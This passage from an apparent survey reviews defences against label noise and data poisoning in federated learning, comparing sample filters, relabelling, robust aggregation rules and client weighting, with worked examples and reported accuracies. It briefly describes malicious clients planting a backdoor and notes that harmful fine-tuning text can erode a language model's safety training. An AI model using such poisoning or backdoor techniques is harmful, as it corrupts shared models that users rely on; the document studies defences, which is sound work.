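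The reference model never trains on the clients' labels, so it cannot memorise their errors. Because all clients share one threshold, the filter can remove every sample from a client whose data are entirely bad, which PROFL's gradient filter would not do. The trusted FEMNIST characters came from only a few writers, so the filter evidently accepted much handwriting that the reference model had never seen. It may reject more good samples in hospital data, because an unfamiliar disease differs more from the trusted cases than unfamiliar handwriting does from the trusted characters.

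The server receives the loss of every sample at every client, though no raw data. Counts of losses in each range would probably work as well, and secure aggregation could sum them across clients. The method also assumes that clients cooperate. The server weights each client by the number of samples that client keeps, so even correct deletions can shift the optimum when clients are heterogeneous.

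### Confident learning

Confident learning needs no trusted data. In *A Robust Federated Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Ovi and Gangopadhyay, 2025), each client runs it locally before federated training. The client divides its samples into, say, five parts. It trains five copies of the model, each on four of the parts, and uses each copy to predict the labels in the part it has not seen. Every sample is therefore predicted by a model that could not have memorised its label.

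The client then computes a threshold for each class $j$, the average probability of $j$ among the samples labelled $j$:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_{\tilde y = j}|}\sum_{x \in X_{\tilde y = j}} \hat p(\tilde y = j; x).$$

A sample labelled $i$ counts as a mislabelled $j$ if its predicted probability for $j$ reaches the threshold $t_j$. If several classes reach their thresholds, the sample is assigned to the most probable of them. Suppose the threshold for cardigans is 0.8. An image labelled "jacket" with a cardigan probability of 0.85 counts as a mislabelled cardigan, and the client drops it. Another image labelled "jacket" with a cardigan probability of 0.7 stays, even though the model gives "cardigan" the highest probability, because 0.7 is below the class average of 0.8.

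*Confident Learning* (2019) points out that the method depends on how the probabilities rank the samples, so a model that is generally overconfident can still find the label errors. Small classes limit the method's precision. If a client has five examples of a class and the true error rate is 39%, the closest the method can come is two in five, or 40%.

Ovi and Gangopadhyay simulated 15 clients and flipped labels between chosen classes. The filter found 88% of the flipped labels in MNIST and 86% in Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, with about 5% false positives. If that means 5% of the clean samples were wrongly flagged, the filter would cut contamination on MNIST from 10% to about 1.4%. They did not train a model on the samples the filter kept, so the effect on accuracy can only be estimated. Without a filter, and with 40% of clients malicious, the model recognised 73% of the images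 of the attacked MNIST digit instead of 99%.

Their CIFAR-10 results show that overall accuracy can hide severe damage to one class. With half the clients malicious, the model's recall on the attacked class fell by about 65 percentage points, but overall accuracy fell by only 6 because that class contributes just a tenth of the average.

The procedure sends the server only an optional score for the overall health of each client's labels. Every client must do several extra training runs, which is a lot for a phone. The method also stops working once about 35% of a client's labels are flipped, because by then all five copies have learned the error and their predictions agree with it. Its findings also do not always match human judgement. On CIFAR-10, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors flagged by confident learning did not align well with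 the ones people recognise.

### Splitting the losses into two groups

Training on all the data for a while and then checking each sample's loss takes fewer resources. Networks usually learn common patterns before they memorise individual errors, so most mislabelled samples have large losses early in training. Small-loss selection uses this difference by fitting a mixture model, which describes the losses as a blend of two bell curves and gives each sample a probability of belonging to each curve.

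Suppose 90% of a client's samples are clean, with losses around 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and the other 10% are mislabelled, with losses around 3 and a standard deviation of 1. A sample with a loss of about 1.24 is then equally likely to be clean or mislabelled. At that loss, the model gives the recorded label a probability of 29%. Removing every sample above it would miss about 4% of the mislabelled samples and discard about 0.1% of the clean ones. The fitting procedure estimates both loss distributions, and the share of samples in each, from the losses.

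*FedCorr* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) applies this split only at clients that seem to have many wrong labels. Each client sends the server one number, the local intrinsic dimension of its model's predictions, which measures how quickly the number of neighbours around a prediction grows with distance. If doubling the radius quadruples the number of neighbours, the dimension is 2. Clean labels produce tight clusters, one per class, while wrong labels scatter the predictions in many directions and raise the dimension. The server fits a mixture model to these scores to separate noisy clients from clean ones. Each noisy client then splits its own samples by loss and replaces the labels of the high-loss group with the global model's predictions. Afterwards, the server fine-tunes the model on clients with an estimated error rate below 10%, the remaining clients use it to relabel their data,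 and ordinary FedAvg runs on all clients.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *FedNoRo*, argue that a single score per client can flag the wrong hospital as noisy. A model trained mostly on healthy patients has higher losses on malignant cases, so a cancer hospital with perfect labels can look as noisy as a general hospital with careless labeling. Each client therefore sends its average loss for each class separately. The server rescales each class to run from 0 to 1, fills in the lowest value where a client has no samples of a class, and fits the mixture model to the clients' lists of per-class losses. Noisy clients keep all their samples but train partly on the global model's predictions instead of the recorded labels, a technique called knowledge distillation. The per-class losses also reveal to the server how hard each class is at each hospital and which diseases a hospital never sees.

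*FedSIR* includes a useful comparison of the two methods on CIFAR-10. Three of ten clients had clean labels, and the other seven had randomly wrong labels at the rates shown. *FedSIR* gives these accuracies in per cent:

| Training | 30% wrong | 50% wrong | 70% wrong | 90% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no filter | 83.1 | 80.8 | 71.6 | 40.2 |
| FedCorr | 75.2 | 73.0 | 67.8 | 64.4 |
| FedNoRo | 82.7 | 81.7 | 81.4 | 81.4 |
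| FedSIR | 84.1 | 83.9 | 83.5 | 83.2 |
| FedAvg, all labels correct | 86.8 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 86.8 |

At a 30% noise rate, FedNoRo does no better than plain FedAvg, but its performance hardly declines as the rate rises. FedCorr does worse than FedAvg at every rate up to 70% and overtakes it at 80%. All methods started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet. This probably helped FedAvg resist moderate noise, because the network already had good features before training on any wrong labels.

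### Memorised errors and rare correct samples

The usual objection to loss-based selection, which *FedRG* makes for federated data in particular, is that it keeps some mislabelled samples and discards some correct ones. Networks eventually memorise wrong labels, which lowers the loss on those samples until the filter keeps them. Correct samples from classes that are rare at a client keep a high loss, so the filter discards them.

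If one rare class in the example above has correct labels but losses around 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the cut at 1.24 would discard about 94% of it. Waiting until the model has learned the class would lower these losses, but by then the model may also have memorised many of the wrong labels, and no filtering time avoids both problems.

The choice of model for computing the loss matters because, as Tian and colleagues found, clients' own models memorise more of their wrong labels than the global model does. Wu and colleagues compute per-class losses with the global model, which seems the better choice. Xu and colleagues compute theirs after local training, when a client's model has just been trained on that client's wrong labels.

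Separate losses for each class make the comparison between hospitals fairer, but they do not help with an unusual subgroup within a class. Real annotators also make most of their mistakes on difficult cases. Wu and colleagues imitate this by having small networks choose the wrong labels, so that ambiguous images are the most likely to be mislabeled. The losses of mislabeled samples then overlap with those of hard but correctly labeled ones, and no cut-off can separate the two cleanly.

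### Looking at features instead of losses

Three methods from 2026 look for wrong labels in the features, the internal description of an image from which a network makes its prediction.

*FedRG* begins by training the network without any labels, so that two altered copies of the same image get similar features. Each client then groups its samples into clusters and records how the samples with each label spread over them. A sample is suspect if it lies in clusters that hold few of the samples with its label. Formally, if $\gamma_{i,g}$ is the probability that sample $i$ belongs to cluster $g$, and $\beta_{c,g}$ is the share of the samples labelled $c$ that fall in cluster $g$, the score is

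$$q_i = \sum_g \beta_{\tilde y_i,\,g}\;\gamma_{i,g}.$$

Here the shares for each label add up to 1 across the clusters. Suppose images labelled "cardigan" are spread over three clusters in shares of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and those labelled "jacket" in shares of 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05. An image with cluster probabilities of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 scores 0.18 as a cardigan and 0.77 as a jacket. A mixture model fitted to these scores separates likely label errors from the rest. Training still uses the suspected samples, but passes them through a learned table of label flips.

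A difficult image can pass this test if it resembles others with the same label, even if its loss is high. The clusters and the record stay on the client. The test can fail because the record comes from the same labels it is meant to check. If a client labels every cardigan a jacket, the record will show that jackets belong in the cardigan cluster.

Zhong, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *FedCova*, change what the network learns as well as how it finds errors. They describe each class by the covariance matrix of its features, which records the directions in which they vary. Leaving out a small constant that makes the method tolerant of errors, a client minimises

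$$\tfrac12\sum_j \pi_j \log\det\Sigma_j - \tfrac12\log\det\Sigma,$$

where $\pi_j$ is the share of class $j$, $\Sigma_j$ is its covariance matrix and $\Sigma$ is that of all samples together. The determinant measures the volume of a cloud of points, so training keeps each class compact while spreading the classes over different directions. The server averages the matrices of all clients. Before correcting its labels, each client subtracts its own contribution, so that its errors cannot confirm themselves. The server sees a full matrix per class, or about 5,000 distinct numbers for 100 features, which is much more than FedCorr's single score.

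In the first step of *FedSIR*, each client finds the main direction of the features in each class and sends two summaries of how much these directions overlap, which reveal little about the client. Wrong labels mix the classes and increase the overlap. Clients judged clean later share the directions themselves, and the others use them to relabel their samples. A noisy client changes a sample's label only if the sample aligns best with the new class's main direction and least with that class's remaining directions, compared with the other classes.

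The papers also test the older methods, with contradictory results. These are accuracies on CIFAR-10 in per cent:

| Test | FedAvg | FedCorr | FedNoRo | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues: 40% of clients noisy, 50% of their labels wrong | 72.4 | 84.9 | 81.5 | 86.5 |
| Same, 60% of clients noisy | 64.8 | 69.5 | 74.1 | 83.8 |
| Same, 60% of clients noisy, 70% of their labels wrong and confused in a fixed pattern | 43.4 | 30.7 | 33.4 | 87.3 |
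| *FedRG*: all clients noisy, 40% of labels randomly wrong | 42.6 | 35.8 | 40.1 | 63.3 |

FedCorr beats FedAvg by 12 points in the first row and trails it by almost 7 in the last. It depends on finding clean clients, and the last test had none. The number of noisy clients seems to matter more than the number of wrong labels. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, FedCorr reached 79.2% when 28% of all labels were wrong but most clients were clean, and 69.5% when 30% were wrong and most clients were noisy.

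The new methods lead in each table, but their inventors ran the tests. In the FedRG test, replacing the ordinary loss with symmetric cross-entropy, a noise-tolerant variant, gave 59.2% accuracy without any filter. FedRG also trains with this loss, so detection can account for only part of its advantage. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the loss alone beat FedRG under random errors, 56.4% to 52.0%.

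### Dropping a sample or correcting its label

Most of these methods relabel or reweight suspect samples, whereas Tuor's filter and confident learning delete them. Whether relabelling is better than deletion depends on how accurate the new labels are. The filter from the start of this section flags 900 bad and 180 clean samples out of 10,000. Deleting them leaves a contamination fraction of 1.1%. If a model instead relabels them with 80% accuracy, 216 of the 1,080 new labels are wrong. With the 100 bad samples the filter missed, the contamination fraction is then 3.2%. Relabelling would need almost 99% accuracy to match deletion on this measure.

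But deletion reduces the amount of training data, especially where errors are concentrated. In the FedSIR experiments, training only on the three clean clients gave an accuracy of 78.7%. Plain FedAvg on all ten clients was more accurate, even when half of the labels at the other seven were wrong. FedSIR closed more than half of the accuracy gap between training on the three clean clients and training on fully correct data. This comparison puts deletion at a disadvantage because excluding the noisy clients also discards their correct samples.

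Relabelling is also only one part of these systems. In a separate test of FedSIR, removing it lowered accuracy only from 85.2% to 85.1% when 30% of the noisy clients' labels were wrong, but from 84.5% to 80.0% when 90% were wrong. In FedCova, with 60% of clients noisy and 70% of their labels wrong, relabelling raised accuracy from 77.9% to 80.7%.

Jiang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning against Noisy Clients via Masked Optimization*, come closest to a direct comparison. Among the methods they tested are Co-teaching, in which two networks pick low-loss samples for each other and ignore the rest, and Joint Optimization, which replaces labels. They used 100 clients on CIFAR-10, with label error rates that rose steadily from zero at the first client to a maximum at the last. With a maximum of 40%, Co-teaching reached 66.4% accuracy, FedAvg 63.0% and Joint Optimization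 57.3%. With a maximum of 80%, Joint Optimization reached 52.1%, FedAvg 45.3% and Co-teaching 43.9%. The methods differ in other ways too, but Co-teaching's fixed filtering rate may partly explain the change in order, since it always ignored 20% of the samples, which is about right for the first case and too few for the second.

The paper's own method, masked optimisation, avoids making a firm decision about each sample. After a warm-up, it finds noisy clients by their per-class losses, as FedNoRo does. It then gives each sample at these clients a set of label probabilities, which starts at the recorded label and is updated along with the network during training. One term in the loss draws the network's predictions and these probabilities together, and another keeps the probabilities close to the recorded label. A third rewards confident predictions, but a mask restricts it to the 80% of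 each batch with the smallest losses. The method reached 71.3% and 61.7% in the two cases above. In a further test, removing the mask lowered the result by about two percentage points.

The method did not show the same advantage on text. On AG News, a dataset of news articles in four categories, it did no better than FedAvg on three of the four kinds of label noise. FedProx, a simple variant of FedAvg that penalizes client models for moving far from the global model, did best overall.

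Relabelling rare samples can do more harm than deleting them. A model that has never learned to recognise a disease will relabel the few correct examples as something more common, and is then trained on the wrong answer. Deleting those examples would only have left it unable to recognise the disease. FedSIR reduces this risk by requiring two tests to agree, though both tests rely on the clean clients' data.

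### Filtering text for language models

When clients fine-tune a language model on private text, a sample can be harmful without containing an error. *FedDetox* (2026) gives the example of everyday emails with sensitive emotional content, which can unintentionally damage a small language model's safety training. A fluent but harmful reply may have an ordinary loss, so a filter has to assess the text's content.

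*Responsible Federated LLMs via Safety Filtering and Constitutional AI* (2025) has each client screen its samples with Llama Guard 3, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. It fine-tunes the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 over 50 rounds, with five of the 20 clients taking part in each round. The training data consist of 6,000 harmful and 14,000 acceptable replies, a contamination fraction of 30%.

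Screening 1,000 samples takes about a minute on an A100, a data-centre processor. Those 1,000 samples are one client's entire share if the clients hold equal amounts of data. A hospital or company could easily do this screening, but *FedDetox* describes such safeguard models as too large for phones and similar devices, and proposes a way to clean the data on them.

The filter also still needs trusted data. Llama Guard 3 received extra training on 10,000 harmful and 10,000 acceptable replies before screening any samples, as many examples as all the clients held together. These replies came from the same benchmark as the clients' data, which probably made the filter's task easier than it would be with real messages. If 30% of the samples are harmful, a filter that catches 90% of them and loses 2% of the others leaves a contamination fraction of 4.2%. To reduce that to 1%, it would have to catch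 almost 98% of the harmful samples.

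## Experiments that exclude or down-weight whole clients

A sample filter protects the model only if the client runs it. A server that can't count on this has only one update per client and perhaps a few summary numbers, such as the client's loss. It can combine the updates by a rule that limits the influence of unusual ones, leave some clients out, or give them less weight. Each update combines the effects of all of a client's samples, so any of these measures affects the good samples along with the bad.

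### Four rules for combining updates

Suppose five clients each send an update of two numbers, the first for a common feature and the second for a rare one. Clients A, B and C send (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0). Client D, a hospital with unusual patients, sends (2, 6). Client E has bad labels and sends (12, 0). The four clean updates average (2, 1.5), and all five average (4, 1.2).

- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each number separately. The first numbers are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 12, and the second are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 6, so the result is (2, 0).
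- The trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values of each number and averages the rest. Dropping one at each end gives (2.33, 0).
- The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. It treats each update as a whole, and a distant update pulls no harder on it than a near one. Here it lies at about (2.4, 0.2).
- Krum assumes that at most $f$ of the $n$ clients are bad. It scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, and returns the update with the lowest score. With $f=1$, B scores 2, A and C score 5, D scores 73 and E scores 181, so the result is B's update, (2, 0). Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates.

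The table gives the distance between each rule's result and the honest average, for E's original update and for a milder one.

| Rule | E sends (12, 0) | E sends (7, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Krum | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Geometric median | 1.3 | 1.3 |

All four robust rules limit E's influence, and would still do so if E sent (1000, 0), which would pull the plain average to about (202, 1.2). But they also lose nearly all of D's 6, the only information any client has about the rare feature. When E's update is mild, losing that information does more harm than limiting E prevents, and the plain average comes closest. In that case, Krum scores E at 41 and D at 73, so a Multi-Krum that kept four of the five updates would drop the honest hospital and keep the bad one.

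When honest clients are fairly similar, robust rules work well. Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, trained 20 clients on CIFAR-10, some of which shifted every label to the next class. With four such clients, FedAvg's accuracy was 41%, while the median, trimmed mean, geometric median and Multi-Krum all reached 90% or 91%. With eight, FedAvg fell to 11% and the others stayed at 89% or more. The shifted minimum alone can't explain the 11%, because correct labels still outnumbered wrong ones overall. Each client made ten passes over its data between rounds, and averaging networks that had moved so far apart probably caused much of the drop in accuracy.

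Giving clients similar data doesn't help when half of them share the same error. Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, gave ten clients identically distributed data and had five of them reverse the order of the labels. On the MNIST digits, plain averaging reached 37% accuracy, the median 41%, and Krum and Multi-Krum 49% and 50%. Kritharakis and colleagues think Krum failed because the bad clients' updates were more alike than the honest ones. Their own method reached 98%. The server computes each client's loss on trusted data, splits the clients into a low-loss and a high-loss group, and averages only the low-loss group. The tests didn't include unusual clients like D, whose cases the trusted data would have to cover.

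### Weighting clients by their loss

Without trusted data, the server can still collect reports from each client on how well the current model fits that client's samples. *Auto-weighted Robust Federated Learning with Corrupted Data Sources* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which three clients train a classifier to separate two classes with a straight line. On clean data, FedAvg finds a line close to the true one. If the first client's inputs contain noise, or all its samples carry the same label, the line moves away from the true one. Leaving that client out would solve the problem, but the server must first identify it.

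Their method, ARFL, learns a weight $\alpha_i$ for every client along with the model. It minimises

$$\sum_i \alpha_i F_i(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \frac{\alpha_i^2}{n_i}, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1,$$

where $F_i$ is client $i$'s loss and $n_i$ its number of samples. The first sum is smallest when the client with the lowest loss gets all the weight. The second is smallest when weights are proportional to the amounts of data, as in FedAvg. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

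For a fixed model, the best weights have a simple form. Rank the clients by loss and let $p$ be the number that keep a positive weight. If these clients hold $N_p$ samples with an average loss of $\bar F_p$, then

$$\alpha_i = \frac{n_i}{N_p}\max\Big(0,\; 1+\frac{N_p(\bar F_p - F_i)}{\lambda}\Big).$$

A client's weight falls linearly as its loss rises, and reaches zero at a loss of $\bar F_p + \lambda/N_p$. Suppose five clients with 100 samples each have losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 2.5, and $\lambda$ is 500, the total number of samples. The cut-off is then 1.75, and the weights are 0.31, 0.27, 0.23, 0.19 and 0. An honest client with a loss of 2.5 would also get zero weight.

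In each round, the chosen clients compute the global model's loss on their own data before training, then return that loss with their updated models. The server recalculates the client weights from these losses, using the last known loss for every other client.

Li and colleagues corrupted 30% or 50% of clients in one of three ways. They shuffled a client's labels, gave all its samples one randomly chosen label, or added strong noise to its images. CIFAR-10 was spread evenly over 100 clients, while each of the 1,039 FEMNIST clients held one writer's characters. These are the mean accuracies in per cent over five runs, with half the clients corrupted except in the clean column:

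| Dataset and rule | Clean | Shuffled labels | Single label | Noisy inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FedAvg | 73.6 | 47.0 | 51.8 | 73.6 |
| CIFAR-10, geometric median | 71.4 | 40.3 | 40.9 | 73.7 |
| CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum | 67.0 | 52.3 | 48.0 | 73.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ARFL | 73.4 | 69.7 | 70.3 | 73.3 |
| FEMNIST, FedAvg | 82.1 | 39.7 | 48.5 | 78.3 |
| FEMNIST, geometric median | 82.1 | 52.0 | 50.8 | 79.2 |
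| FEMNIST, Multi-Krum | 79.4 | 42.4 | 67.1 | 79.8 |
| FEMNIST, ARFL | 82.3 | 81.4 | 81.3 | 79.4 |

ARFL recovers most of the accuracy lost to wrong labels. It gains little or nothing when inputs are noisy, because noisy images still have the right labels and so do little harm. FedAvg's results with wrong labels varied widely, with a standard deviation of 21 points for shuffled labels on FEMNIST.

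ARFL can tolerate corruption in half the clients because their errors are unrelated. Fifty clients with independently shuffled labels share no pattern for a model to learn, so the clean clients remain the largest group with a common pattern. On FEMNIST, accuracy stayed above 79% even with 70% of clients corrupted. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't handle such rates if the corrupted clients all bias their data in the same direction, as they would if they used the same faulty labelling software.

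The clean column makes ARFL look better than it should, because Li and colleagues chose $\lambda$ according to whether the data were clean, which an operator may not know. They set it to the total number of samples for corrupted data and to 10,000 times that for clean data, and the larger value makes ARFL almost identical to FedAvg. In a test with ten clients, three of them with shuffled labels, the bad clients' weights fell to zero when $\lambda$ was at most 2.5 times the number of samples. With a very small $\lambda$, one client got all the weight and accuracy fell.

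The method also relies on clients to report their losses honestly, because a client that reports a tiny loss gets a large weight and can dominate training. Li and colleagues also note that when clients differ strongly, it is hard to tell a corrupted client from one that is "just different".

### When plain averaging leaves less error

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, show that this confusion can cost more than the bad labels themselves. In their setting, some clients have any share of their labels changed but otherwise follow the training procedure. The remaining error is the average squared gradient of the honest clients' loss after many steps. Four quantities determine it:

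- $\delta$ is the share of clients with poisoned labels.
- $A$ is the largest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and the honest clients' average gradient.
- $\xi$ is the largest distance between one honest client's gradient and that average, so it measures heterogeneity.
- $\rho$ describes the robust rule. Its result is never further from the honest average than $\rho$ times the distance of the most unusual honest update.

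The remaining error is then at most of order

$$\delta^2A^2 \ \text{ for plain averaging}, \qquad \rho^2\xi^2 \ \text{ for a robust rule}.$$

If a share $\delta$ of the updates lie at most $A$ from the honest average, they can move the overall average by at most $\delta A$, and squaring this gives the first expression, $\delta^2A^2$. The second expression follows from the definition of $\rho$.

In the five-client example, $\delta$ is 0.2, and $\xi$ is 4.5 because of client D. When E sends (7, 0), $A$ is about 5.2 and plain averaging is off by $0.2 \times 5.2 \approx 1.0$. When E sends (12, 0), $A$ is about 10.1 and the error rises to about 2.0. The median is off by 1.5 in both cases, which is a third of $\xi$.

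No rule can guarantee a $\rho$ below the smaller of $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ and 1. This minimum is always larger than $\delta$, and it is 1/3 when one client in five is bad. Since both bounds have the same constant in front, plain averaging has the lower bound whenever $A$ is no larger than $\xi$. Even against a rule with the smallest possible $\rho$, plain averaging still has the lower bound up to $A = 1.25\,\xi$ when 10% of clients are bad, and up to $A = 2.5\,\xi$ when 30% are.

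Whether $A$ stays that small depends on how much wrong labels can change a gradient. Peng and colleagues work this out for softmax regression, a linear classifier for several classes. A sample's gradient is its input multiplied by the differences between the predicted probabilities and the label. These differences lie between $-1$ and 1, so the gradient is never more than twice as long as the input, whatever the label. If each honest client holds a single class that no other honest client has, $\xi$ is of the same order as this limit, and $A$ can't be much larger. If all honest clients have the same distribution, $\xi$ is close to zero while $A$ is not, and the comparison favours robust rules.

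A lower bound shows how much any method could improve on this. For every method that doesn't know which clients are bad, there is a case in which the remaining error is at least

$$\frac{\delta^2\min(A^2,\xi^2)}{8}.$$

The proof again uses two situations that the server cannot tell apart, this time with only labels changed. In one, all honest clients have label 1 and the poisoned ones have label 2. In the other, some honest clients have label 2 and the poisoned ones have label 1. The gradients of the two honest objectives differ by $\delta\min(A,\xi)$ at every point, so no model can be optimal for both. When $A$ is at most $\xi$, the bound is of order $\delta^2A^2$, which plain averaging achieves. The upper and lower bounds match only up to a constant factor, with constants of 15 and 1/8 respectively.

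Peng and colleagues then compare specific rules under strong heterogeneity, where $A$ and $\xi$ are of the same order. Among these rules, FABA repeatedly drops the update furthest from the average until it has removed the assumed number of bad clients, and centred clipping shortens any update that lies too far from a reference point. The table gives the remaining error as a multiple of $\xi^2$, with constants omitted.

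| Rule | Order of the error | $\delta = 0.1$ | $\delta = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | $\delta^2$ | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Trimmed mean | $\delta^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ | 0.016 | 0.56 |
| FABA | $\delta^2/(1-3\delta)^2$ | 0.020 | 9.0 |
| Centred clipping | $\delta$ | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Lower bound | $\delta^2$ | 0.010 | 0.090 |

When 10% of clients are bad, the bounds for the trimmed mean and FABA are close to that of the plain average. At 30%, FABA is near its breakdown point of a third, and the trimmed mean's bound is about six times that of the plain average. Including the omitted constants changes the order of the rules. With nine honest clients and one bad one, the proven values of $\rho^2$ are 0.08 for FABA, 1.3 for the trimmed mean and 2.4 for centred clipping, compared with 0.01 for $\delta^2$. All of these are upper limits, so they can't be used to predict which rule will be most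 accurate on real data.

### The ten-client experiments

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions with nine honest clients and one that changed every digit label $b$ to $9-b$, so a 3 was labelled 6. In a stronger attack, the bad client gave each image the label to which the current model gave the lowest probability. With softmax regression on MNIST and the data divided at random, the robust rules performed almost as well as training without an attack, and plain averaging was clearly worse. When each client held a single class, plain averaging did best under both attacks. It also did best with a small neural network on MNIST and a larger one on CIFAR-10, where the trimmed mean failed. The measured values of $\xi$ and $A$ were close to each other in the one-class case, as the theory requires.

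All methods stayed below the no-attack accuracy in that case, partly because the bad client held the only examples of its digit. No rule for combining updates could have recovered the correct labels for that digit.

A larger set of runs varied heterogeneity and the share of labels that the bad client flipped. The parameter $\beta$ controls how evenly the digits are spread across clients. At $\beta = 5$ the clients are similar, and at $\beta = 0.01$ most hold only one or two digits. LFighter, the fifth method, groups the clients' gradients and discards the smaller, denser group. Accuracies are in per cent for a small neural network on MNIST.

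| $\beta$ | Labels flipped at the bad client | Plain average | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 94.4 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| 5 | all | 94.2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 93.7 |
| 0.1 | none | 94.1 | 92.5 | 94.0 | 91.7 | 91.3 |
| 0.1 | all | 83.3 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 80.5 |
| 0.01 | none | 94.6 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 80.1 |
| 0.01 | all | 85.1 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 72.6 |

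In the fifth row, no client had wrong labels, yet every robust rule lost accuracy, from 3 points for centred clipping to more than 14 for the trimmed mean. A client that holds nearly all the 7s is the only one pushing the model to recognise them. Its update lies far from the rest, so the rule discounts it round after round, and the model learns that digit badly. Flipping one client's labels changes its gradient about as much as giving it a different digit would.

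The fourth row is an exception to the claim in the paper's title. With $\beta = 0.1$ and every label flipped, FABA and LFighter beat plain averaging by about 11 points. The honest clients probably still shared enough digits for the bad one to stand out, and removing it did little harm. LFighter also beat plain averaging by 11 points at $\beta = 0.03$. Plain averaging regained the lead at $\beta = 0.03$ when the bad client flipped 80% of its labels or fewer, and at $\beta = 0.05$ when it flipped 60% or fewer. Plain averaging therefore does best when the data are very uneven or the labels are only partly wrong, and careless work is more likely to produce partly wrong labels. Peng and colleagues report one figure per setting without a spread, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

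### How far the result reaches

Plain averaging is safe only as long as $A$ is limited, and a Byzantine client can make $A$ arbitrarily large. In one test by Karakulev and colleagues, four of 20 clients reversed their updates and multiplied them by four, which roughly cancelled the updates from the 16 honest clients. FedAvg stayed at 10% accuracy on all three datasets, no better than guessing, while the median still reached 85% on CIFAR-10.

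A model with limited average error can also contain a backdoor. In the same study, when four clients planted a backdoor, FedAvg's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images was 92%, but it misclassified 99% of marked images as the attackers intended, compared with 8% for Multi-Krum. The bound of order $\delta^2A^2$ does not limit these errors because it applies to the honest clients' average loss, and those clients have no marked images.

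The theory also assumes that every client sends a gradient, or a running average of gradients, after each step, so it doesn't cover FedAvg with many local steps. Those extra steps may be why FedAvg did so much worse with flipped labels in the tests by Karakulev and colleagues. The clients in those tests were also more alike, with $\beta$ at 0.5 or 1, whereas in the other experiments robust rules caused large losses only when $\beta$ was 0.1 or lower.

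*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to networks without a server, where clients combine models only with their neighbours. A client with three neighbours combines four models, including its own, so one bad neighbour makes a quarter of them bad, even if only a tenth of the whole network is bad. The error of robust rules depends on this local share and on the layout of the network, while the error of weighted averaging doesn't depend on the layout. In an example with ten clients, each holding data for one digit and one of them bad, weighted averaging performed well on both layouts tested, and five robust rules did worse than it on one of them.

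### Soft weights instead of exclusion

Newer methods try to avoid a firm decision about each client. Karakulev and colleagues estimate the probability $\pi_k$ that client $k$ is honest and use it as the client's weight. The server computes the weighted average of the updates and their spread around it, then recalculates each probability from the client's distance to that average:

$$\pi_k \leftarrow \left(1 + \frac{K-\sum_j \pi_j}{\sum_j \pi_j}\cdot\frac{1}{p(w_k)}\right)^{-1}.$$

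$K$ is the number of clients, and $p(w_k)$ is the height of a bell curve at client $k$'s distance from the average. The server repeats these steps until the values settle. It needs neither the clients' losses nor the number of bad clients, which it estimates as $K - \sum_j \pi_j$. (As published, the algorithm starts with every probability at 1, where the formula leaves it, so a working program needs a slightly lower start.)

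On CIFAR-10 with flipped labels, this method reached 88% or 89%, slightly below the median's 90% or 91%. Against reversed updates from eight of the 20 clients, it reached 88% and the median 64%. It matched FedAvg when there was no attack. But its only evidence is still a client's distance from the others, so a client like D would probably get a low probability too.

After a server drops the bad clients, the remaining ones may have few examples of some labels, and weighting them equally does not correct this. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem. Like ARFL, its method minimises the weighted sum of the clients' losses over both the model and the weights, but it replaces the $\lambda$ term with two hard limits. No client may have a weight above $t$, and at most $s$ clients may have non-zero weights.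 With ten clients, $s = 8$ and $t = 1/8$, the method must drop two clients and weight the others equally. A higher $t$ lets the weights vary.

Each step takes two exchanges with the clients. In the first, the server collects gradients and uses the current client weights to compute a trial model. In the second, the clients return their losses and gradients at the trial model. A client's weight then rises if its first gradient points the same way as the weighted gradient at the trial model, and falls in proportion to its loss. The server sets all but the $s$ highest weights to zero and adjusts those $s$ to meet the limits.

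In a run on MNIST with 40% malicious clients and very uneven data, the weights of honest clients soon stabilized, while those of malicious clients stayed close to zero. Parsa and colleagues report the largest gains over earlier methods in settings of this kind. However, their objective rewards low losses and agreement with the other clients without measuring the balance of labels, and an honest client with rare cases may have neither low losses nor agreement. The server must also choose $s$, which requires some idea of how many clients are bad.

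### Removing a client or only its bad samples

The harm from excluding a client depends on the client's other data. Suppose ten clients have 1,000 readings each and jointly estimate their mean. Seven have only clean readings, with mean 2. At the other three, 30% of the readings are bad, with mean 12. In the first column below, the three clients' clean readings also have mean 2. In the second, they have mean 5, so the correct overall mean is 2.9.

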